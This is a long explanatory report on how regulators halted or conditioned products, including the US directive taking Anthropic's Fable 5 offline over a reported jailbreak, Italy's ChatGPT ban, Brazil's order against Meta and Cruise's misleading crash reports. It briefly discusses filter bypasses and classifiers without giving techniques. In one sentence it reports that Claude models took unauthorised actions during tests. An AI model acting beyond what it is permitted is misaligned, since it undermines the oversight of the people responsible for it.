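Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

This is good evidence that the reported flaw gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the government was wrong to worry. The model behind Fable 5's filters belonged to a class that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for the general public, and an official who saw one way past the filters might reasonably fear that somebody would find a better one. Anthropic's answer was that the long search for a universal jailbreak had found none. How much that should reassure anyone is a matter of judgment,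 and the government never disclosed whether it knew something the testers did not.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected to the process. It wanted a power set out in statute and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in an essay published two days before the directive. Bills that would create a power to halt models are now before Congress.

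The legal basis was also weak in places. Commerce often uses private letters to tell a chip maker that it needs a licence for a particular buyer, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it odd that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries and then restricted foreigners from every country. Export specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how most people use an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). No court had ruled on these legal questions when Commerce lifted the controls.

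Anthropic had also told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company told Axios. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. The order came three days later anyway. A company in this position has less reason to see government testing as protection against such an order, but it still has reason to test so that it can find flaws before another company, such as Amazon, does.

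### What Anthropic gave for the return

By 16 June, talks in Washington had reached an impasse. Officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts at the time. Many security experts consider such safeguards impossible, and the government eventually settled for less.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks suspect requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stops the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. When a request is blocked, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

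Anthropic said from the start that some attacks would succeed, whereas the companies behind Grok had claimed that the worst images were impossible to generate. The government accepted a measured failure rate on one known attack. That figure comes from Anthropic, and officials were never bound to accept it, but it gave the two sides something to agree on.

The classifier is the best-documented change that followed the directive, but the directive may not be its only cause. Amazon had already reported the flaw to Anthropic, which might have fixed it anyway. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body inside Commerce, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, Commerce's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter.

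Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards for these and future models, according to Frenkel and Swanson. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and offers no hearing or appeal.

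Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement:

- Government partners will get earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about significant ways past its safeguards, and let it test the repairs.
- A new team will watch the main channels for reporting such flaws around the clock.
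- Anthropic will give staff and computing power to joint research.

It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. With an agreed scale, the argument of 12 June would have had shared measures of severity. Amazon's finding would presumably have rated low on the first measure, since other models could match the results.

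Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it describes the list of commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The threat behind the list is new. A promise to cooperate on future releases means more when the other party can remove the product from the market, and Lutnick explicitly tied the commitments to the directive by writing them into the letter that ended it.

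The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer kept formal authority over the decision to launch. Government testers gained earlier access to the models but no formal veto, though their objections would be hard to ignore. By September Lutnick was satisfied, and he told Axios' Mike Allen that Anthropic had "done what we asked". Neither the company nor the department has published an assessment of whether Anthropic met each commitment.

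### OpenAI's delay without an order

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. The government asked it to start with a small group, so on 26 June OpenAI gave access only to selected partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described this limit as short-term and attributed it to the government's request. The public release followed on 9 July, so the request delayed it by about 13 days.

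OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were participating. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes tighter control, with the government approving each customer and only about 20 partners at launch. During those two weeks, officials had a say in OpenAI's release decision, a role that the company's own rules don't mention. OpenAI had concluded that the model did not reach the Critical level for cyberattack in its Preparedness Framework, and said that government control over access should not become the long-term default.

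CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a green light, a White House official rejected the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, citing the executive order of 2 June. Perez says the government's leverage comes from voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI first signed in 2024.

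The Anthropic directive probably made it look riskier for OpenAI to refuse the government's request to limit its next model release. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight, and one person told Axios that the lasting effect would be companies afraid to cross the White House. But OpenAI had been showing the government its plans since before the directive, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff a limited start was the quickest way to a wide release. What OpenAI has published doesn't show how much the directive changed its decision.

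Losing a model they already relied on disrupted Anthropic's customers far more than a two-week wait for a new model disrupted OpenAI's. A company that expects officials to object at some point would rather hear the objection before launch, so it has a reason to show them the model early, even when no law requires it.

### The later pauses

Anthropic's release process changed again in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause on general releases until the company's misuse filters improve. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei described the wait as an experiment. Separately, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

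Amodei presented these measures as first steps towards the rules he wants Congress to pass, and said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. He did not link the measures to the June directive when giving his reasons, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) does not link them either.

Other pressures were closer in time. Anthropic had paused some training after Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and their teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to product work. Fortune (2026) dates the start of those moves to April, two months before the directive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release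 of its next AI model* that by November people in the AI safety community were also criticising the company more sharply.

A connection between the June shutdown and the release pause is still plausible, because the pause concerns misuse filters and a gap in those filters set off the shutdown. A company that has lost a product that way might well prefer to hold the next one back until the filters are better. A connection with the 14-day wait is less plausible, because the wait governs Anthropic's use of a model in its own research and would have made no difference to the dispute over Fable 5.

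Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and Nolan reports that the price jumped on news of the pause. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that holding back a model can cost a company less than the lost sales alone would imply.

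## Data protection bans: ChatGPT in Italy and Meta AI in Brazil

Three years before the US government took Fable 5 offline, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT out of the country. In 2024, Brazil's data protection authority stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. Each order ended within two months, after the company had met or accepted a list of conditions. These conditions work like launch requirements set by an outside body, although the authority writes them only once the product is on the market.

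The Italian authority enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the Brazilian authority enforces a similar national law. These privacy laws mostly govern how a company uses information about people, not whether its model is dangerous.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 440 people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Italian data protection authority's final decision. The Garante opened an inquiry and raised wider objections. It said that OpenAI had not properly told people it trained models on their data, had shown no legal basis for doing so, and let children sign up without an age check, and that ChatGPT made false statements about real people.

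On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot can't answer anyone without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023).

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, and OpenAI had to meet the first seven before ChatGPT could return. The table combines some of the conditions.

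| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it trains on people's data, and show the notice before sign-up | 30 April | Published a notice and linked to it from the home, login and sign-up pages |
| Let people object to training on their data, and have false information about them corrected or deleted | 30 April | Added an online form for objections and deletions; said it was still researching corrections |
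| Stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest", which can allow a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people |
| Ask users their age | 30 April | Blocked anyone who gave an age under 13; let in 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had agreed |
| Introduce real age checks | Plan by 31 May, start by 30 September | Hired Yoti, a company that estimates age from a selfie or checks an identity document or credit card |
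| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Bought newspaper space and gave an interview without the Garante's agreement |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order, although OpenAI had not met all of the Garante's demands. The Italian text of the demands called for an age gate that would keep out minors, but a teenager could pass OpenAI's by claiming to have a parent's permission. The Garante accepted less than it had asked for, as US officials later did over Fable 5.

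OpenAI did worst on the information campaign, which was due after ChatGPT returned to Italy. It told the Garante that it had no marketing department and little more than a month to prepare. That is a reasonable excuse, and OpenAI reported its choice of age checks a day before the September deadline, so the episode is weak evidence that a company stops trying once its product is back. But the Garante could no longer keep ChatGPT off the Italian market until OpenAI complied, as it could with the first seven conditions, and had to threaten a fine or a new ban instead.

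### What changed outside Italy

The Garante required several of the new tools only for people connecting from Italy. OpenAI offered its objection and deletion form to users across Europe, and ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the Garante as saying that some of the new information also reached users outside Europe. Yoti's age checks applied only in Italy. OpenAI may have limited them because age checks cost money for each user and turn some people away, while one privacy notice can serve everybody, but the Garante's decision doesn't record OpenAI's reasons.

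OpenAI had good reason to consider regulators outside Italy. Italy was a small market for the company, with 1.8 million monthly ChatGPT users in March 2023, but every EU data protection authority applies the same regulation. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU at the time, so any of these authorities could have acted against it. They set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two days after the Garante published its conditions.

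Some of the privacy work had begun before the order. OpenAI and its outside lawyers started on the legal documents on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft of their impact assessment on 24 February. That month, OpenAI also put a form online for users who objected to training on their conversations. People who did not use ChatGPT had no such option, and OpenAI told the Garante that it added one after the authority intervened. The option for non-users and the age checks are the changes most likely to have resulted from the order.

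None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to delete or retrain a model, whereas the FTC had made Everalbum delete its own.

### A fine annulled in court

The inquiry continued after ChatGPT's return, and on 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58 per cent of its 2023 turnover. Of this, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, poor notices and lack of age checks, and €5.68 million was for the failed information campaign. The campaign was a condition of ChatGPT's return, and the fine for disobeying it was nearly 18 times the €320,000 fine for not reporting the March data breach to the Garante. The fine for the unreported breach was lower partly because the breach affected few people and OpenAI had reported it to the Irish authority.

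The decision's most important point for companies planning a launch was when they must comply. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had to document its legal basis only after Europeans took it up as a service. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it starts processing people's data. On this reading, the GDPR already required companies to document their legal basis before launch, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT without doing so.

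On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI, holding that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland once OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its main base in the EU (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). When a company works across the EU, the authority in the country where it has its main base normally takes the lead. The Irish subsidiary gained that status on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had brought formal charges. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The Garante's decision had been the only final GDPR decision of this kind in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

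OpenAI began setting up the Irish subsidiary before the ban, so the ban did not prompt it. But the ruling gives other companies a reason to set up in the EU country they prefer before an authority elsewhere finishes a case against them.

The court noted that any national authority can still take provisional measures when it considers them urgent. An emergency order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, while the fine took 19 months and was later overturned.

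The emergency route depends on the company wanting to negotiate, because a list of conditions is of little use against a company that says the law does not apply to it. In January 2025 the Garante restricted the use of Italians' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them (Garante Privacy, 2026).

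### Meta goes further than the Brazilian order

A new Meta privacy policy that took effect in Brazil on 26 June 2024 allowed the company to train generative AI on users' public posts. Six days later the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, ordered it to stop. The penalty was R$50,000 (roughly $9,000 at the time) for each day of noncompliance, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024).

The daily penalty of $9,000 equalled about two seconds of Meta's revenue, which averaged about $370 million a day in 2023. Facebook had 102 million active users in Brazil. If their posts were worth more to Meta than the penalty, it could have paid and still profited.

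TRPlane, a Spanish-language site, reports that Meta responded to the ban by also halting its AI assistant in Brazil, although the ANPD had prohibited only the training. The following month, X agreed in an Irish court to stop training Grok on Europeans' posts, but it kept offering Grok. Meta may have worried that its AI features would collect new data in breach of the order. It may also have wanted Brazilians to see what they were losing because of the dispute. Nothing Meta has published establishes why it halted the assistant.

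The ANPD also required Meta's data protection officer, an executive or a legal representative to sign a statement that the training had stopped. A false statement would have been much more serious for the signer than the R$50,000 penalty was for Meta.

Meta asked the authority to lift the order or allow more time. On 10 July the ANPD upheld the order because Meta had given no dates for the safeguards it promised and no evidence that any were in place. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, the ANPD did extend the deadline for the statement by five working days, accepting that Meta could not technically confirm sooner that the processing had fully stopped. Proving that no Brazilian data was still reaching a training system evidently took longer than blocking users, which OpenAI and Anthropic could do within hours.

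The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta submitted a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training began, to make it easier for both users and non-users to object, and to replace identifying details in the data before training. It still could not use data from anyone under 18. Meta began sending the notices on 3 September, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil*. Because of the 30-day notice period, training could not restart before October. The order lasted 59 days but delayed training by about three months.

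In Europe, Meta already did much of what the order required. It had told EU users about the new policy by email and in its apps, while Brazilians had to find the change in its privacy centre and then take eight steps to reach the objection form. The ANPD cited this difference against the company. The order therefore made Meta treat Brazilians more like Europeans. The Future of Privacy Forum found nothing in the decisions about whether Meta had already trained on Brazilian posts or what should happen to that data.

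Ronaldo Lemos, of the Institute of Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, told Fortune (2024) that the order would "very likely" encourage other companies to be less open about their use of data. Meta's publication of its policy change had led to the order. A company that trained on the same posts without announcing it would have given the ANPD less to act on. Lemos was making a prediction, but companies do have this incentive, and an authority can weaken it by also investigating those that announce nothing.

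### Launching one country at a time

If a banned product can return only after meeting a regulator's conditions, companies can be expected to look for such conditions before they launch. Google did so in June 2023, ten weeks after the Italian order. It planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU, but the Irish Data Protection Commission said it had not received the information it needed. Google waited until 13 July and launched with extra privacy controls, although nobody had issued an order. The Italian ban made an order seem more plausible, but Google did not cite the ban as its reason for waiting.

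Meta's delay in Europe was much longer, and its explanation is less convincing. In June 2024 the Irish authority asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts. Meta replied that without those posts it could offer only a "second-rate experience", and held its assistant back. It launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, using a model that it said it had not trained on those posts. The missing data therefore had not made a launch impossible. Meta also gave its explanation while it was arguing with the regulator, and delaying the product helped its case.

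Apple attributed one European delay to competition law rather than privacy law. In June 2024 it said it would withhold its new AI features from EU users that year because of the Digital Markets Act. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. Here too the company chose which reason to give, and outsiders could not see whether the features were otherwise ready.

A company can easily block one country when an order depends on users' location, rather than on their nationality as in Anthropic's case. This also limits what a national order can achieve, because users elsewhere keep the same product during a block or delay, and a company that sells in many countries can put off the changes for as long as it can do without the country that issued the order. OpenAI and Meta both wanted to return, and the changes they made to do so were either easy enough to extend to other countries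 or already built for Europe.

### More work for lawyers and privacy staff

The two authorities mainly demanded notices, legal assessments, objection forms and signed statements, which lawyers and privacy staff prepare. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, so answering several European authorities at once was a burden. When it later argued for a lower fine, OpenAI told the Garante that a dedicated team handled deletion requests and that the measures it added after the intervention had become part of the company's structure. The Garante counted several of these changes in OpenAI's favour.

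Privacy lawyers at OpenAI and Meta are probably harder to ignore now that they can point to a market their company lost when it launched without the right documents. But neither authority required the company to let its privacy staff stop a release, and no public document shows that either company has given them that power.

Safety staff gained even less from the Italian case. OpenAI told the Garante that experts had tried to draw harmful answers out of GPT-4 before its release, but it said this in its defence, and the Garante did not order more such testing. The charge closest to safety staff's work concerned ChatGPT's false statements about people. The Garante treated this as a continuing violation and referred it to the Irish authority without ruling on it.

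## Cruise: a suspended permit and an incomplete account of a crash

On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits that allowed Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, to operate cars without a driver. Three weeks earlier a Cruise car in San Francisco had run over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had not told the DMV about the dragging.

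The public knows far more about how Cruise made its decisions than about how xAI, OpenAI or Meta made theirs. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and then published the firm's report (Cruise, 2024). *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that General Motors was also the firm's client and that the report leaves out GM's internal discussions. The lawyers did not interview any regulators, so their report is better evidence of what Cruise's staff knew than of what officials saw.

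### The crash

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the street against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked too late, ran over her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had lost track of the woman as she fell. The software registered a side impact, although she was in front of the car, so it pulled the car over instead of making an emergency stop. The car set off again after less than a tenth of a second, with the woman underneath, and reached 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped for good.

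### What Cruise knew and what officials heard

Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from the data that the car had probably moved with the woman trapped under it. He posted this at 3.45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 members. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the dragging came up. The full 45-second video reached the channel at 6.28 a.m., and senior leaders discussed the dragging at a meeting that began at 6.45.

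Before they knew that the car had dragged the woman, communications staff had drafted a line for reporters saying that it came to a complete stop immediately after hitting her. The leaders decided not to change Cruise's public account, and staff kept giving reporters the false line into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact.

Cruise also briefed five sets of officials that day.

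| Officials | Video | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | Cut out before the car moved again; Cruise sent a full copy at 1.40 p.m. | Nothing |
| DMV | Disputed | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, played several times without problems | Confirmed it when they asked |
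| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services | None; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered it | Nothing |

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage its officials saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended the meeting said that Wood played the full video, though the connection kept failing, but one agreed with the DMV. A search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Wood had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that this didn't matter because nobody told the DMV about the dragging.

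The commission's analyst remembers Cruise giving her an actively misleading account. In a sworn declaration published by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), she says Cruise told her by phone that the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance. Cruise's employee says he offered her the video, which she denies. Two internal messages from that month support him.

NHTSA also requires written reports that describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report, on 3 October. In the second, about a week later, it repeated the first account and said it had no updates. General Motors, which had once hidden a deadly fault in its own ignition switches, urged Cruise to describe the dragging, and Cruise did so in a third report on 3 November.

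### Why nobody said it plainly

Cruise planned to play the full video at each meeting and then answer questions. Staff called this letting the video speak for itself. But when Wood's home internet connection failed, none of his colleagues described the missing part, and officials who hadn't seen the end of the video wouldn't know what to ask about it.

According to notes from a meeting shortly before the NHTSA briefing, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise's team drafted an answer in case NHTSA raised it. After the briefing, somebody marked that item in the talking points as not discussed. Another lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received a copy.

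No single person controlled what regulators heard. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, wanted to approve every video and statement for the media. Government affairs staff arranged the briefings and wrote talking points, and different people attended each briefing. Wood, an engineer, presented the evidence. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, attended the DMV meeting and said he left still unaware of the dragging. Safety staff and engineers presented a detailed analysis to senior leaders at 12.40 p.m., after the NHTSA and DMV briefings ended, but nobody corrected the record with either regulator.

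The legal department left the written reports mainly to a paralegal, who said he knew nothing about the dragging when he drafted the first one. Fenrick and the communications director had to approve that draft, and nobody discussed adding the dragging to it. The paralegal could file the second report without anyone's approval if he thought nothing had changed. He had asked colleagues for updates and misread a reply about the woman's medical condition as meaning there was no news at all.

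Many of the people involved also saw outsiders as opponents. On the night of the crash, the head of government affairs wrote about "media and enemies", and his deputy replied that Cruise was under siege. They had a real grievance, because early news stories blamed Cruise's car for the whole accident and didn't mention the Nissan. But staff made the same argument in meetings with regulators, explaining what the Nissan had done but not what their own car did next. When NHTSA said it would open an investigation, Cruise questioned the agency's motives in its talking points and called such investigations punitive. On 16 October an officer of the California Highway Patrol told Cruise that it had a duty to volunteer facts.

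Dan Luu, an engineer who summarised the report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If he is right, an AI company dealing with its first safety regulator could easily make the same mistake.

### From one suspended permit to a national halt

The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the company's vehicles were not safe for public operation and because it had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the second movement. The order took effect at once, and asking for a hearing would not delay it. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that a suspension has no set length. Cruise could still test cars in California with a human driver at the wheel.

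Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere in the United States, although the DMV had authority only in California. On 3 October, the safety and engineering teams had suggested grounding the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided then that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA on 2 November, explains the reversal. Engineers had spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations. They estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, Cruise would have expected at most about half such a collision in the little over 5 million miles its cars had driven. The report lists these findings, the DMV's decision and public trust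 as reasons for the halt.

The estimate did not contradict Vogt, since an event that happens once in tens of millions of miles is rare. The biggest change since 3 October was that Cruise had lost its California permits, so the suspension probably did more than the new safety data to stop the cars in other states. Before the suspension, the safety staff could only recommend a halt.

Cruise and General Motors owned all 950 recalled vehicles, so no customer had to return one. Cruise wrote a software update that would have kept the car still after it hit the woman. By 2 November it had installed the update in its test cars with human drivers, and it promised to update the driverless cars before they returned to the road. Like a company that hosts its own chatbot, Cruise could switch off or replace its product on its own.

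### Did the threat to the permit cause the silence?

Cruise had an obvious motive to play down a fault in its cars, because it had a great deal to lose. In June, General Motors' chief executive had repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030 (Insurance Journal, 2023). On 10 August, the California Public Utilities Commission had approved an expansion of Cruise's driverless taxi service (*Resolution TL-19145*, 2023). On the morning after the crash, the director of the DMV was due at Cruise's offices to discuss putting more cars on the streets of San Francisco.

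Some of what staff did fits that motive. Quinn Emanuel found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The DMV also had to ask for the video, requesting footage from nine cameras on 10 October. Three days later Cruise showed it footage from only six, leaving out the angles that showed the dragging best. Cruise uploaded the full video later that day, after officials insisted.

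In November 2024, Cruise also admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. Prosecutors were independent of Cruise and had been able to interview witnesses and read some privileged documents, but a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. The admission makes it harder to believe that the false record was an honest mistake, though prosecutors do not mention the permit as a motive in their account.

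Other facts point to bad management rather than a plan to hide the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within three hours of the briefing, and an hour before it filed the report that left out the dragging. It also showed the video to the city's police, fire and transport officials, who could tell the DMV about it. The DMV did learn of the dragging from another agency.

Cruise also misled journalists, who had no power over its permit. Its head of communications advised against correcting the story because he wanted to avoid another round of coverage. The report describes no talk of losing the permit before 23 October, when a political consultant warned Cruise that the DMV was considering suspending it. The government affairs executive who took the call said she was "so taken aback", which suggests that Cruise's staff had not been thinking much about that penalty three weeks earlier.

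Bad management therefore better explains what happened on 3 October. It is a less convincing explanation for the following days, when several employees knew that regulators had missed the dragging and could have told them in one email. The threat to the permit may have contributed indirectly, because bad headlines could slow the company's expansion, but no document shows that anyone reasoned this way.

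No one can say whether Cruise would have kept its permit if it had been candid. The DMV's finding that the cars were unsafe did not depend on what Cruise had disclosed. But withholding information gave the department a second reason to suspend the permit, and it turned a fault that engineers could fix within a month into a dispute about whether officials could believe anything Cruise told them.

### The terms of Cruise's return

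Vogt resigned in November 2023. By January 2024, 11 employees involved directly or indirectly in the regulatory briefings had left, and Cruise had cut 24 per cent of its staff. The layoffs hindered the investigation. Quinn Emanuel learned only afterwards that two remote operators had described the car moving after the impact. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

Before the DMV would consider reinstating its permits, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show how it had tested its changes, and describe new safety procedures and training. It also had to say why it had not shared complete data at first and what it had changed so that it would do so in future. These demands went further into the company's engineering than the privacy conditions Italy set for OpenAI and Brazil set for Meta.

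Quinn Emanuel recommended a small regulatory team that reports directly to the chief executive. It also recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve every accident report. Cruise appointed Steve Kenner as chief safety officer in early 2024, and CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* refers to him by that title. Cruise says it carried out the outside review's recommendations, according to TTNews' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

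Three authorities imposed penalties over what Cruise had failed to report:

| Authority and date | Payment | Further duties |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | Send collision reports to the commission |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Regular reports and meetings for two years, which NHTSA could extend by one |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 | A safety compliance programme and annual reports; prosecutors can revive the charge within three years if Cruise breaks the agreement |

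Claims Journal (2024) reported that the commission fined Cruise $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000. Even the maximum fine was too small to make anyone disclose information sooner, and the suspension hurt Cruise much more than the fines. All three payments together come to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of what Cruise paid the injured woman. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) puts that settlement at $8 million.

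NHTSA's settlement came closest to setting conditions for a launch. The *Consent Order* required Cruise to report every 90 days on the safety benchmarks it had to meet to keep or expand its service, and on those that would make it shrink the service. Cruise also had to report material software updates and known traffic violations. Cruise chose the benchmarks but had to agree with NHTSA on which measurements to report. The order did not give Kenner or anyone else on the safety staff the power to stop a launch.

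Cruise restarted driving with human supervisors on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), but never ran a driverless taxi service again. On 10 December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and move Cruise's work into driver assistance for ordinary cars. Cruise's first 90-day safety report was not due for another two weeks, so the company never faced a real decision to expand under the new arrangements.

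General Motors said that building up the business would take considerable time and money in an increasingly competitive market, and did not blame the suspension. By then it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and its main rival, Waymo, was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week. Cruise lost a year to the suspension while Waymo kept growing, which probably contributed to the decision, but General Motors might have given up on such an expensive project anyway.

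### Waymo's voluntary recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed four software recalls with NHTSA between February 2024 and December 2025 without being ordered to.

| Filed | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck while it was under tow |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a telephone pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
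| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses |

In the first case, Waymo had updated its whole fleet about a month before it filed the recall. The recall did not interrupt its service, and Waymo risked little by reporting a problem it had already fixed.

The last two recalls were less spontaneous, because NHTSA was already investigating. The school bus recall also shows that a company can report a fault without fixing it. The school district in Austin, Texas, said that Waymo's cars kept passing its buses after the software update. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own inquiry.

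Waymo's record looks much better than Cruise's, but Cruise had also recalled software before the crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), from April of that year, covers 300 vehicles. Being open about a fault carries little risk for a company when the fault has hurt nobody and an update can fix it. On 3 October 2023, the crash had badly injured a woman, Cruise had no fix, and the head of the DMV was on his way to its offices to talk about expansion. None of Waymo's four recalls put it in a comparable position.

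## General Motors and Takata: recalls and daily fines

Waymo owned all of its recalled cars, so it could repair them with a software update. In February 2014 General Motors (GM), Cruise's parent company, began recalling cars that belonged to about two million drivers. Each driver had to visit a dealer for a new ignition switch. GM engineers had known about the faulty switch for nearly a decade. That spring the US government fined GM $7,000 a day for not fully answering questions about the delay. The following year it fined Takata, a Japanese airbag maker, $14,000 a day for failing to cooperate with an investigation.

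### How a recall works

A car maker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days. It must also notify owners and dealers, repair the cars free of charge, and send NHTSA quarterly progress reports.

The five-day reporting period begins when the company decides that a fault is a safety defect, so a company might hope to delay reporting by delaying the decision. NHTSA, citing rulings from two 1980s cases against GM, instead counts from the day the company knew or should have known about the defect. But outsiders can apply that test only after they see the company's documents.

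At GM, one committee recommended whether to recall a car, and a committee of executives made the decision. NHTSA can inspect a company, demand documents and sworn answers through "special orders", and judge whether a repair is adequate. If the company refuses to act, NHTSA can decide that a defect exists and order a recall.

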